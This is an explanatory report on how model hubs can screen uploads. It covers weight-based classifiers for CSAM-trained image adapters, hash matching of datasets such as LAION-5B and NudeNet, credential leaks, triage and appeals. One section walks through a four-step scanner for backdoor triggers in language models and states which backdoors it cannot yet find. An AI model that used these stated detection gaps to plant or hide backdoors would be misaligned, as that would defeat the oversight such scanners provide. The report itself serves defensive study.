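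The researchers calculated u₁ for 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and joined the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. They trained a simple classifier on lists like this to learn how much weight to put on each number.

The researchers couldn't lawfully train the classifier on CSAM adapters, so they made 957 harmless ones, each with a single subject. Of these, 300 were for synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, 300 were for different genera of living things, and 357 were for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The researchers varied the adapters' training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use them as a shortcut.

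The classifier's average AUROC across the seven subjects was 0.976. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of a category above a random example of something else, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the classifier had to pick one subject for each adapter, its average accuracy across subjects was only 76%, mostly because it confused similar categories such as birds and scenes. A version that distinguished the three age groups had an AUROC of 0.993.

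Some of this success came from recognising which collection the pictures came from, not what they showed. When the researchers trained a bird detector on adapters from two collections of bird photographs, it scored 0.957. When they trained it on adapters from one collection and tested it on adapters from the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection they used for training. This is less of a concern for the age result because all the faces came from one collection, but for the same reason that result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on faces from elsewhere.

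### Unfamiliar base models and subjects

A classifier of this kind works with only one base model. Other base models have different layers, so u₁ produces a list of a different length. Africa and colleagues trained separate classifiers for two newer families and got similar scores. They also surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hub, which gives the shares in this table:

| Base model | Share of adapters on the hub | Numbers per adapter | AUROC, seven subjects | AUROC, age |
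|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0% | 12,480 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| SDXL | 18.5% | 83,200 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Flux | 68.7% | 58,368 | 1.000 | 0.978 |

Each time a new base model becomes popular, the hub therefore has to make another set of labelled adapters and use the same method to train a new classifier. That is manageable, since about 80 adapters per subject were enough to reach 0.97 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Altered base models are harder to handle, because a classifier trained on standard SDXL might do worse on adapters for Illustrious and Pony, which the survey counted as SDXL.

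The age classifier has less trouble with adapters for unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers gave it 627 adapters for things like birds and textures, it was never more than 70% confident that one belonged to an age group. It made no errors in this test, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.5%. At that rate, a hub that received 4,000 unrelated adapters a day would get at most about 20 false alarms.

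The harder problem is that age is only a proxy for abuse. The classifier would flag an adapter for children's portraits, which is usually legal, and nobody has shown that it would flag one trained on abuse images. It might also miss an adapter if only a minority of its training pictures show children. When the researchers mixed pictures of adults and children, the classifier became more likely than not to choose "child" only when children made up about 55% of the mix.

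### A test on illegal adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on adapters made for CSAM. They worked with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and authorised bodies kept the adapters throughout.

Their method, Gaussian probing, resembles trajectory classification. The tester loads the adapter into its base model and supplies random noise with no prompt. The model begins to remove the noise in steps, as it would to make a picture. At each step the tester records the signals, H, in one or more middle layers, but never converts the result into an image. The adapter's fingerprint is the average over m samples of noise and T steps:

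Φ = (sum of all the recorded H) ÷ (m × T).

An adapter trained on a narrow subject should shift these signals even without a prompt. A classifier then learns to identify the kind of training from the shifts.

The researchers compared the illegal adapters with about 1,000 ordinary and adult ones from Civitai. The classifier found every CSAM adapter: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for Flux. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the ordinary adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.21% for Flux. It also flagged roughly 2–4% of the adult adapters, but some of these flags may be correct, because the adapters' makers could have trained them on abuse images without anyone noticing.

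Perfect recall on so few examples doesn't show that the classifier's true recall is perfect. A classifier with a true recall of 85% would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 18 examples in the smallest group. It would have about the same chance of a perfect score on the group of 34 if its true recall were 92%, and on the group of 74 if it were 96%. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection on a working hub.

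They also checked whether a classifier might rely on superficial habits of the people who make adapters. On Civitai, for example, makers of adapters for adult content tended to use different training settings from other makers. When the researchers removed some of these differences without changing what the adapters did, the AUROC of a classifier that read the raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This is good evidence that probing depends more on what an adapter does than on how someone made it.

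Probing takes more computing than reading u₁, which needs no GPU. With 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps each, probing one adapter takes nearly as much computing as making 1,024 pictures. At two seconds per picture, each adapter would take 34 minutes, and a hub would need about 95 GPUs to keep up with 4,000 adapters a day. Fewer samples may be enough. The Flux test used only four, because of limits on computing and security.

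The two methods also make different mistakes. Africa and colleagues found that probing was better on birds, scenes and textures, while u₁ was better on age. Combining them raised the average score on the seven subjects to at least 0.993.

### Why weights can't yet identify a victim

Both methods recognise only categories, so neither can identify adapters that depict a particular deepfake victim. Mai and colleagues describe doing so as an open problem. Researchers have partly reconstructed people's identities from weights alone, so a hub might one day compare an adapter's weights with a photograph the victim supplies. The hub would also have to show that the adapter's maker combined her likeness with sexual images, which is harder.

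Another approach, membership inference, tests whether a particular picture was in a model's training data. It tends to work better on small adapters that have nearly memorised a few pictures, as many deepfake adapters have. But Mai and colleagues consider the false-alarm rates too unreliable for legal use, and the test can only detect a training picture that the tester already has. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) describes an audit for chosen subjects, but according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, it also requires a few images of the subject, which a hub can't lawfully hold if the subject is child abuse.

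### Hidden triggers

Reading u₁ can reveal some subjects that an uploader has hidden behind a trigger. Africa and colleagues made 60 adapters that produced a face of a certain age only in response to a trigger, and 60 that needed no trigger. The classifier identified the age groups perfectly for the adapters without triggers and with an AUROC of 0.83 for those with triggers. Among the adapters with triggers, it did best on those that produced children's faces (0.96) and poorly on those that produced youths' faces (0.68).

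The classifier could also tell the hidden adapters from the open ones without error. However, the researchers had made all the hidden ones in the same way, so it may have learned to recognise that method and might miss adapters hidden by another.

Backdoors in language models are harder to find because the hidden behaviour could be almost anything. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for them in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the trigger does. Unlike the methods for image adapters, it runs the model and produces text, which is usually lawful. It works in four steps:

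1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so some of the resulting text may contain the trigger.
2. It collects many such outputs and picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger makes the model's answers much less varied. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the others, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
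4. It ranks the fragments by these effects and flags the model if one scores highly enough. A person can then try the suspected trigger.

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that responded to a trigger with a fixed phrase, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a very small sample for estimating the false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

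A backdoor that makes a model produce a fixed phrase is the easiest kind to detect, because the model's answers become nearly identical. The scanner also recovered working triggers for most of a smaller group of models that wrote insecure code, but this was harder. The results don't show that it can find backdoors whose effects vary widely, or backdoors triggered by a topic or situation rather than a particular string of words. They also don't cover the largest open models, which have many times more than 14 billion weights.

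TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, spent several years on the same problem. The two main approaches in its final report, also from 2026, are analysing weights and searching mathematically for an input that would work as a trigger. This search can produce false alarms because some clean models have "natural" triggers, inputs that cause strange behaviour although nobody planted them. A hub that found a trigger would still have to decide whether the uploader had planted it.

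### Readiness for a hub

These methods work well enough to justify trials, but a hub couldn't safely use them to remove models automatically. The laboratory adapters had one subject each, and the researchers knew the base model. Adapters on a hub may mix dozens of subjects, and users may combine several adapters at once. Africa and colleagues didn't test u₁ on adapters that change only the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. Neither they nor Suriyakumar and colleagues showed that their methods could screen full models, which are also common on hubs.

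False alarms are also harder to resolve here than in other kinds of screening. If ten of a hub's 100,000 image adapters were for making CSAM, a classifier with the 4.21% false-alarm rate for Flux would wrongly flag about 4,200 others. A reviewer could confirm or dismiss most other kinds of violation by running the model, but can't lawfully do that here. The reviewer would have to rely on the description, the account's other uploads and any training records in the file. Africa and colleagues found detailed records in only 21% of the adapters they surveyed, and the Internet Watch Foundation notes that people can often remove such records entirely.

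More labelled examples would help, and they exist. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, including some trained to depict known victims. But few organisations may lawfully keep such files, and Suriyakumar and colleagues had only 126. Researchers without access have to use stand-ins such as age or adult pornography, and Mai and colleagues say it is still unknown when results from these stand-ins apply to the files they cannot access.

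The British scheme could ease the shortage. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), ministers will be able to let organisations possess illegal image generators for purposes such as testing. An authorised body could then keep a reference collection of these generators and run hubs' classifiers on it. The hubs would receive only the detection and error rates, not the files.

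Deciding how much to publish about a detector would be difficult, because other researchers need details to check it, but uploaders could use the same details to evade it. Africa and colleagues withheld two evasion techniques that had worked moderately well against their classifier. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who expected some organisations to start using Gaussian probing with Thorn, asked anyone who found a weakness to report it privately and wait for a fix before publishing.

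## Checking datasets

A dataset is usually much easier to vet than a model, because reviewers don't have to guess a trigger or run anything. A program can read the items one by one and flag any file that breaks a rule, and a reviewer can then confirm the finding.

### Contents a hub can't read

Some datasets link to files instead of containing them. The best known is LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion web addresses of pictures, with their captions. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, discarded its own copies of the pictures, so anyone training a model on them must download them from the original websites. To check the pictures, a hub that hosts the list would also have to download them, including any that are illegal to possess.

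The content at a link can also change. If a website closes and someone else buys its address, a link to a picture of a dog may lead to pornography a year later. The list of links stays the same, so a hub that checked it on the day of upload would see no reason to check it again.

A hub can't read encrypted files without the password. Some people encrypt files for innocent reasons, such as keeping test answers out of models' training data, but a hub could still ask for the password before publishing them. Gating a dataset limits which users can access it, but the hub can still read the files on its own servers.

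The other obstacle is volume. Ayrey's search for passwords covered about 815,000 public dataset repositories on Hugging Face, holding 7.6 petabytes (7.6 million GB) of data, and finished without errors on about 670,000 of them. A program that read 1 GB a second would need 88 days to read it all, or less than a day if 100 copies shared the work. But a person who looked at 5.5 billion pictures for a second each would need more than 700 working years.

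### Matching images against lists of known CSAM

The Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) and similar bodies keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A hub can check the hash of each picture in a dataset against these lists, so its staff don't have to open the picture. This also helps legally, because most American institutions aren't allowed to view such material even to verify it, according to the AI Incident Database.

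The kind of hash that identifies copies of model files also works on pictures, but only on exact copies. Saving a photograph at a smaller size gives it a completely different hash. A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like, so a small change to the picture changes the hash only slightly. A simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 digits.
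3. Count the places where these digits differ from those of a known picture.
4. Report a match if they differ in no more than, say, five places.

Resizing or brightening a picture leaves most squares on the same side of the average, so perhaps two or three digits change, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 digits.

The tolerance also allows false matches. If the hash digits of unrelated pictures were random, two pictures would match by chance about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons. Comparing 5.5 billion pictures with 16 million known ones takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, which would produce some 40,000 false matches. Chance matches are far rarer with Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a widely used tool for finding abuse images, because its hashes are much longer.

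Thorn applies the same idea to video by hashing each visually distinct scene. Its matching service used more than 57 million hashes in 2024, according to Business Wire.

### Classifiers for unknown images

Lists don't include pictures that investigators haven't seen. To check those pictures, a hub needs a classifier that estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse.

Pornography of adults is usually legal, so the classifier has to recognise age as well as sexual content, and age is harder. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects progress reports from technology companies for Thorn, which did not audit them. In it, Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, reported about 95% accuracy at detecting sexual content and generally lower performance at estimating age. Even at 95% accuracy, a classifier would make 35,000 mistakes in a collection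 of 700,000 pictures, so people legally allowed to view the results have to confirm them.

### LAION-5B

Developers had flagged some child abuse images from LAION-5B in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, told Tech Policy Press that his check was prompted by an outsider whose warning had led to no action.

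*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined PhotoDNA, exact hashes and classifiers with a nearest-neighbour search. The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar pictures. It starts from a known abuse image and finds the pictures with the closest embeddings, some of which may be abuse images that haven't been catalogued. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, the researchers started from 27 PhotoDNA matches in one segment of the dataset.

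According to IT World Canada, the researchers submitted the links to PhotoDNA's online service without viewing the pictures and reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and C3P confirmed the matches where possible. The researchers counted at least 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely CSAM, or about one link in 5.8 million.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because publicity can lead people to illegal material before anyone has removed it.

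Withdrawing the list did not remove copies that people already had. Stanford urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it, according to Fortune (2023). Stanford also wanted hubs to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, whose makers had used parts of LAION-5B. It asked Hugging Face, as a distributor of training data, for better ways to report and remove links to abuse.

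In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had stored hashes of the original pictures in early 2023, so it could compare them with lists from its partners without opening a single link:

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

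The lists overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including Stanford's 1,008. If LAION had used only the Internet Watch Foundation's list, it would have found fewer than 1% of those links. A hub that says it matches images against known CSAM should therefore also say whose lists it uses.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected CSAM, because many of the links probably no longer work. But the bound holds only for images its partners already knew about, and LAION used exact hashes, which would also have missed resized copies of those images.

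LAION also removed pictures that scored above 0.95 on an automatic measure of sexual content if their captions contained suspicious words. The filter cut about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter version of the dataset, without most of the sexual images, leaves out 176 million. Only a tiny fraction of these pictures could have been illegal, so the same filter would be useless as grounds for accusing an uploader. It works for cleaning because a dataset of 5.8 billion links can lose 65 million without much effect. The score would not have been enough by itself, since 92 of the images Stanford found scored below 0.95.

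People who had built their own datasets from LAION-5B could compare the old and new lists and delete whatever LAION had removed. The comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because those few are mixed in with tens of millions of others. If the picture at a link has changed, a user can detect this by checking the download against the stored hash and discard it if the two don't match. Both versions are on Hugging Face, where users must state their affiliation to get access.

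### NudeNet and later finds

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to develop software that detects nudity. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse or other harmful material involving minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. C3P didn't look for images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

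That is about one image in 1,000, thousands of times the rate in LAION-5B. The difference is unsurprising, because NudeNet's makers, unlike LAION-5B's, were looking for nude pictures. A hub with limited time would find more by checking collections of sexual images first.

Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered NudeNet since June 2019. More than six years later, C3P sent a removal notice, after which the identified images were no longer available there. By then, over 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 that C3P examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Some researchers had therefore probably downloaded abuse images unknowingly while working on tools to detect sexual content.

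According to Portnoff and Simpson, Google told Thorn that it had detected several instances of CSAM in 2025 while preparing training datasets, and had reported them before training any models on the data.

### Personal data and passwords

Hugging Face's *Experimenting with Automatic PII Detection on the Hub using Presidio* (2024) describes a trial feature that estimates how much personal data a dataset contains. Presidio, an open-source program, looks for patterns such as the format of an email address and uses machine-learning models to recognise information with no fixed format. Users can consult the estimate before training a model, and dataset owners can use it to check their filtering.

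Pattern matching produces false alarms. For example, payment card numbers must pass a standard arithmetic check, but one in ten random numbers of the same length also passes it. Some datasets deliberately include labelled personal details to train programs like Presidio. A program also can't easily judge whether a detail is sensitive, because an address might belong to a shop or to someone hiding from a violent partner.

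People sometimes have to report harmful content. In 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. None showed abuse, so no list of illegal images would have included them. LAION could confirm only some of the concerns but removed every link that matched.

Passwords and access keys are easier to check, because a program can test whether they work. But removing them is difficult because people copy data from one dataset into another. Ayrey found that 44% of the working credentials on Hugging Face were in more than one dataset. Someone had pasted one key into a chatbot conversation, and it ended up in 1,131 datasets. Deleting it from one dataset would leave it in the other 1,130, so the owner has to cancel the key.

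These repeated keys can also show which datasets are copies. Two uploads of nearly the same collection of code shared all 19,977 of their keys. A hub could likewise use repeated items to trace copies of a harmful dataset, even if an uploader had renamed or rearranged them.

The leaked keys Ayrey found included 787 working keys to Hugging Face accounts. Of these, 237 allowed changes to files, so anyone who found one of them could replace a trusted model or dataset with a malicious one.

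### Sources and consent

A dataset's page may state where its contents came from, but this information can be missing. Of the 22 datasets that Wang and colleagues traced from tailored image generators, only 11 had a stated source. Five of these came from websites, four from other image generators and two from curated collections.

Even when a dataset's source is stated accurately, the people shown in it may not have consented to its use. A woman who posts a photograph of herself on Instagram has agreed to let people see it, but not necessarily to let them train a model of her. Metaphysic requires the film studios that supply its data to get permission from the people shown, and its staff review every item. A hub that accepts uploads from strangers has no such contract with them.

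Four of the seven sexually explicit datasets in the group carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label. Three other datasets focused on copyrighted or trademarked characters. In almost every case, the dataset's subject matched the harmful service the model offered. A dataset can therefore be good evidence of what a model is for, even if the model's page is vague.

Only 26 of the tailored models on Hugging Face, about 4%, named a dataset in a structured field. The other hubs have no such field, so their uploaders can disclose training data only in the description.

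### What a dataset shows about its models

A harmful dataset gives a hub reason to examine every model trained on it, but doesn't prove that those models are harmful. The proportion of harmful items matters a lot. One abuse image would be a minute part of the training data for a general image generator trained on a billion pictures, but more than 3% of the data for an adapter trained on 30. A model's maker may also have filtered the dataset before training.

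A model trained on a clean dataset isn't necessarily safe either. Portnoff and Simpson explain that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children to produce abuse images, even if their training data contained none. A hub should therefore check whether a training set contains both kinds of material, as well as checking for illegal images.

Most models can't be traced to their data, because few uploaders name a dataset and those who used a harmful one have good reason not to. Someone who fine-tunes a model may name the data they used without knowing what the base model was trained on. An uploader can also name a dataset that is private or that its owner has since deleted, so the hub's visitors can't see what it contains.

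### What hubs disclose about their checks

According to its documentation, Hugging Face scans both models and datasets for malware and passwords, but none of the documented scans matches pictures against lists of known CSAM. Hugging Face may do this without announcing it, but outsiders can't tell which lists it would use, whether it would check pictures inside compressed files, or how many datasets it has removed. It is also unclear whether the trial of personal-data reports became permanent.

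Hugging Face and Civitai helped write Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide to preventing child sexual abuse. Thorn's 2025 progress report covers 11 companies, including Civitai but not Hugging Face.

Civitai is better placed to check training data because users have to give it their images when it trains LoRA adapters for them. It told Thorn that it checks all of these training sets with software and human review, and looks for adult sexual content in any set that shows children. By April 2025 it had found 74 instances of CSAM and reported them all. It didn't say how many training sets it had checked, so the rate is unknown.

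At that time Civitai did not yet match pictures against verified outside lists, though it was seeking a licence for PhotoDNA. A picture of a known victim could therefore get through if the software and the reviewer both thought she was an adult. Civitai was also considering asking uploaders to confirm that they had cleaned their training data. It would have to trust that confirmation for adapters that people train on their own computers.

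## Combining the signals and acting on them

When somebody trains an adapter at home, the hub can inspect the file, its page, the account's history and any reports from other people, but not the training images. None of the checks on these is accurate enough to rely on alone, and they take anywhere from a fraction of a second of computing to an hour of a specialist's time. The hub therefore has to decide which uploads get which checks, and how to act on the results.

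### A working order

A hub can run some checks on every upload because, for most uploads, they take seconds or minutes and don't need a GPU. It compares the file's hash with those of models it has removed, scans for malware, matches any pictures against lists of known CSAM, and reads the name, description, links and account history. A match with a known abuse image or a confirmed deepfake adapter justifies blocking the upload immediately, but most other signals only justify a closer look.

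Checks that take more compute, such as running a model or comparing its weights, should go to uploads that look suspicious or have become popular. The lighter checks can also help the hub choose which test to run. If the model's page names a person, the hub can test whether the adapter consistently generates the same face. If the page names an abliterated parent model, a refusal test makes more sense. If the page suggests CSAM, the hub shouldn't run the model at all and has to rely on the weights, the account and help from authorised bodies.

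Human reviewers then check whatever still looks suspicious, using all the results. A picture of an unknown woman is weak evidence by itself, but much stronger if the same account has already posted ten confirmed deepfake adapters.

User reports can arrive at any stage, and some should go directly to a human reviewer. For example, no automated test can settle a complaint about consent. Once a reviewer confirms a violation, the hub can search its existing uploads for the same hash, account or payment link.

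### An example with 10,000 uploads

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are violations. It screens the metadata of all of them, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. This flags 90 violations and 495 of the 9,900 harmless uploads, or 585 in all. The hub then runs behavioural tests on those 585, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. (All four rates are illustrative.)

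| Stage | Uploads | Violations among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Flagged by metadata | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Also flagged by tests | about 122 | 72 | 59% |

Reviewers get about 122 uploads and find 72 violations. The other 28 violations stay up unless somebody reports them. Ten of these had pages that raised no suspicion, and 18 looked suspicious but passed the test. The hub should keep a record of those 18, because a later complaint about one of them would be much more credible with that record than on its own.

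Reviewing 122 uploads at 15 minutes each takes about 30 hours, compared with 146 hours for all 585. If Hugging Face received 10,000 uploads every two and a half days, it would need two reviewers instead of seven or eight. Testing the 585 uploads would cost about $195, at ten minutes each and $2 per GPU-hour, compared with about $3,300 for all 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, so a harmless model that triggers one is no more likely than other harmless models to trigger the second. This is often false. A harmless adapter for drawing adult cartoon characters may have a suspicious description and also score highly on a test for sexual images. If the test wrongly flagged 40% of the 495 harmless uploads instead of 10%, reviewers would get 270 uploads and precision would fall to 27%, and in the worst case they would get all 495 harmless uploads.

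Both checks can also miss the same violations. If an uploader leaves the page blank, there is nothing for the metadata screen to check and the tester has no trigger to try. This overlap doesn't reduce the number of violations found in the example. A test that catches 80 of the 100 violations overall will catch between 70 and 80 of them among the flagged uploads, and it will catch the most when both checks miss the same ones.

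Shared failures do more damage if the hub reviews every upload that either check flags. With independent checks, only two violations would get through, but reviewers would have to look at over 1,500 uploads. If the test also missed every violation that the metadata screen missed, ten would get through, and the hub would have run 10,000 tests without finding any additional violations.

A hub can reduce the problem by choosing a second check that looks for something different from the first. For example, testing for a recurring face would clear many adapters that draw adult content but don't depict anyone in particular. The hub should also measure the test's error rates on uploads that the metadata screen has flagged, because rates measured on ordinary uploads may be far too low.

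### Before publication, after it, or at a download threshold

Checking models before publication is the only way to stop a harmful one before anyone downloads it. Very few uploads in the example would face a long delay, which is the usual objection to these checks. The hub could publish 9,415 uploads after the initial checks, hold the other 585 for a ten-minute test, and keep about 122 of those for a reviewer. About 50 of the 122 would be harmless, which is one in 200 of all harmless uploads. Waiting a day or two for review could still hurt a developer who has announced a release for the morning of the upload.

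A check before publication is never enough because uploaders can replace the files or rewrite the page afterwards. The hub has to repeat the quick checks after every change and recheck old uploads when it gets a better scanner or a longer list of banned hashes. Some evidence, such as complaints and signs of real misuse, appears only after publication.

The third option is to test a model only once it reaches a certain number of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted 1.7 billion unique downloads of more than 2 million models on Hugging Face, an average of at most 850 each. A small fraction of the models probably accounts for most of these downloads, so a hub could cover most downloads by testing only those models.

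The download threshold for testing would have to be low. The tailored image generators that Wang and colleagues found on Hugging Face averaged 699 downloads each, and the five malicious language models that Düzgün reported averaged fewer than 500. If testing began at 1,000 downloads, most of these models would probably never be tested, and the rest would be tested only after they had been downloaded 1,000 times.

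Reviewing files only after they reach a download threshold suits malware and backdoors, because the harm grows with the number of people who load the file. It doesn't suit deepfake adapters, because an adapter that depicts a private person can ruin her life even if only three people, all of whom know her, download it. Hubs should check these adapters before publication, and can use download counts to decide which general-purpose models to test in more depth.

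### Choosing a response

Removal is only one of the things a hub can do about a flagged upload:

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | A scanner found something odd but not clearly harmful | Users learn to ignore it |
| Adult-content tag | Lawful sexual or violent material | Visitors can click past it |
| Lower ranking | A doubtful model that breaks no clear rule | Direct links still work |
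| Gated access | A risky model with real uses, such as security research | Fewer outsiders can see and report it |
| Holding for review | Strong but unconfirmed evidence of serious harm | Delays some harmless uploads |
| Removal | A confirmed violation | Existing copies survive |
| Account ban | Repeated or plainly deliberate violations | The person can open a new account |

The milder responses sometimes do less than people expect. Hugging Face's adult-content tag shows visitors a message with a button to continue, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* describes as a disclosure tool, not a verified access control. The message warns people who would rather not see the page, but it doesn't keep out a 14-year-old or someone looking for a deepfake model.

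A hub can use strikes to decide when to ban a user. The ICO's *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, describes systems that record each violation and ban a user who reaches a set number. It also mentions blocking particular features, so a hub could stop someone from uploading but still let them download. Strikes are fair to people who misunderstand a rule, but a hub should immediately ban someone who uploads a password stealer.

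As ConductAtlas points out, Hugging Face's policy sets no escalation thresholds or notice periods. An uploader can't tell from the policy whether a first mistake will lead to a label or to losing their account.

How sure a hub needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an upload is a violation, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is one, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is better on average when

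p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

If failing to act on a violation is nine times as bad as acting on a harmless upload, the hub should act whenever p is above 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and to 80% if wrongly acting is four times as bad. Nobody can measure H and C precisely, but the formula shows why the same evidence may justify one response and not another. In the example, an upload that both checks flagged had a 59% chance of being a violation. That is high enough to justify a short hold, which does little harm if it is wrong, but automatic removal would take down about 50 harmless models along with the 72 violations.

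### What errors cost

A harmful model that vetting misses can hurt people who have never heard of the hub. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers release general models, other people adapt them and share the results on hubs, and undressing apps run the adapted versions for customers with no technical skill. They cite the research company Graphika, which counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023. One model left up on a hub could supply several such services.

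Kamachee and colleagues conclude that hubs that don't moderate proactively amplify this harm, and that obstacles help even when determined people can get round them. They compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers behind imperfect filters, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make intimate images of particular people. Stable Diffusion's developer released the weights with a filter that anyone could switch off, and people soon used derivatives of the model to make such images. The comparison is good evidence that obstacles matter, but it probably overstates what a hub can achieve, because a hub controls only the download, while OpenAI controlled every use of its model.

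Removing models by mistake can harm several groups. Safety researchers upload models with deliberate backdoors so that other people can test scanners on them, and removing one may make a published experiment impossible to repeat. Artists who draw lawful nudes are also at risk because they use much the same vocabulary as people who make abusive adapters. Wrongly disabling a model can also break other people's software if it fetches the model from the hub each time it starts.

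Small developers have the most to lose because, unlike large laboratories, they can't call someone at the hub. In a spring review of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) reported that models from individual users, or from groups without a clear geographic base, account for about half of all downloads. Trusting only established companies would therefore put much of what people use under suspicion.

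### Notice, reasons and appeals

An uploader can't correct a mistake without knowing what the hub did and why. A useful notice lists the file, the rule, the evidence, how to appeal, and whether software or a person made the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give such reasons for most restrictions. Hubs that worry about people using the reasons to evade the next check can name the rule and the file without revealing a classifier's threshold.

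Hugging Face's public report threads give the uploader a kind of notice. For serious allegations, though, the hub should hide the file before telling the uploader, who might otherwise copy it elsewhere.

Hugging Face's terms of service and content policy differ on appeals. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* notes that the terms allow removal at the company's sole discretion and don't specify any notice or appeal. Under the separate content policy, users can send complaints about moderation decisions to legal@huggingface.co, and they must confirm that what they write is truthful. Hugging Face promises a response but sets no deadline for resolving a complaint. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, users can go to a certified out-of-court body under the Digital Services Act, and ConductAtlas quotes the company's commitment to take part "in good faith".

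At GitHub, the employee who made the original decision considers the appeal first, and a different employee reviews it independently if the first would reject it. This is a sensible use of staff time because the first employee can correct a mistake without a second review. GitHub promises a final decision on every legitimate appeal.

People who report models also need a way to appeal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lets a reporter challenge a decision to leave something up. If the reporter wins, Mozilla tells both sides and acts against the content. If someone repeatedly sends abusive or baseless appeals, Mozilla can stop processing that person's appeals for up to six months. A similar rule on a model hub would let a deepfake victim appeal if a reviewer wrongly dismissed her complaint.

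Appeals change many decisions on other kinds of platforms. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reported in February that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions thanks to the Digital Services Act. The figure comes without the number of decisions that stood, so it can't give an error rate, but it means that a hub without a working appeals process would probably leave many mistakes in place.

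An older case shows how giving reasons for a removal lets outsiders check whether a hub applies its rules consistently. During Joe Biden's presidency, Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. A co-founder said one was removed because using it for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software it was built with, and because impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* then found models on the site that did essentially the same thing with Biden's voice.

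The rule against impersonation without consent applies equally to Biden, so it doesn't explain why Hugging Face removed the Xi models and left the Biden ones up. The removals became public weeks after the company confirmed that China had blocked its site, which raised the suspicion that it was trying to please the Chinese government. Alternatively, people may have complained only about the Xi models. The evidence doesn't settle this, but outsiders could at least compare the stated reasons with what stayed up. In October 2026, by contrast, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, left similar ones up, and gave no reason.

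### Would vetting give hubs too much power?

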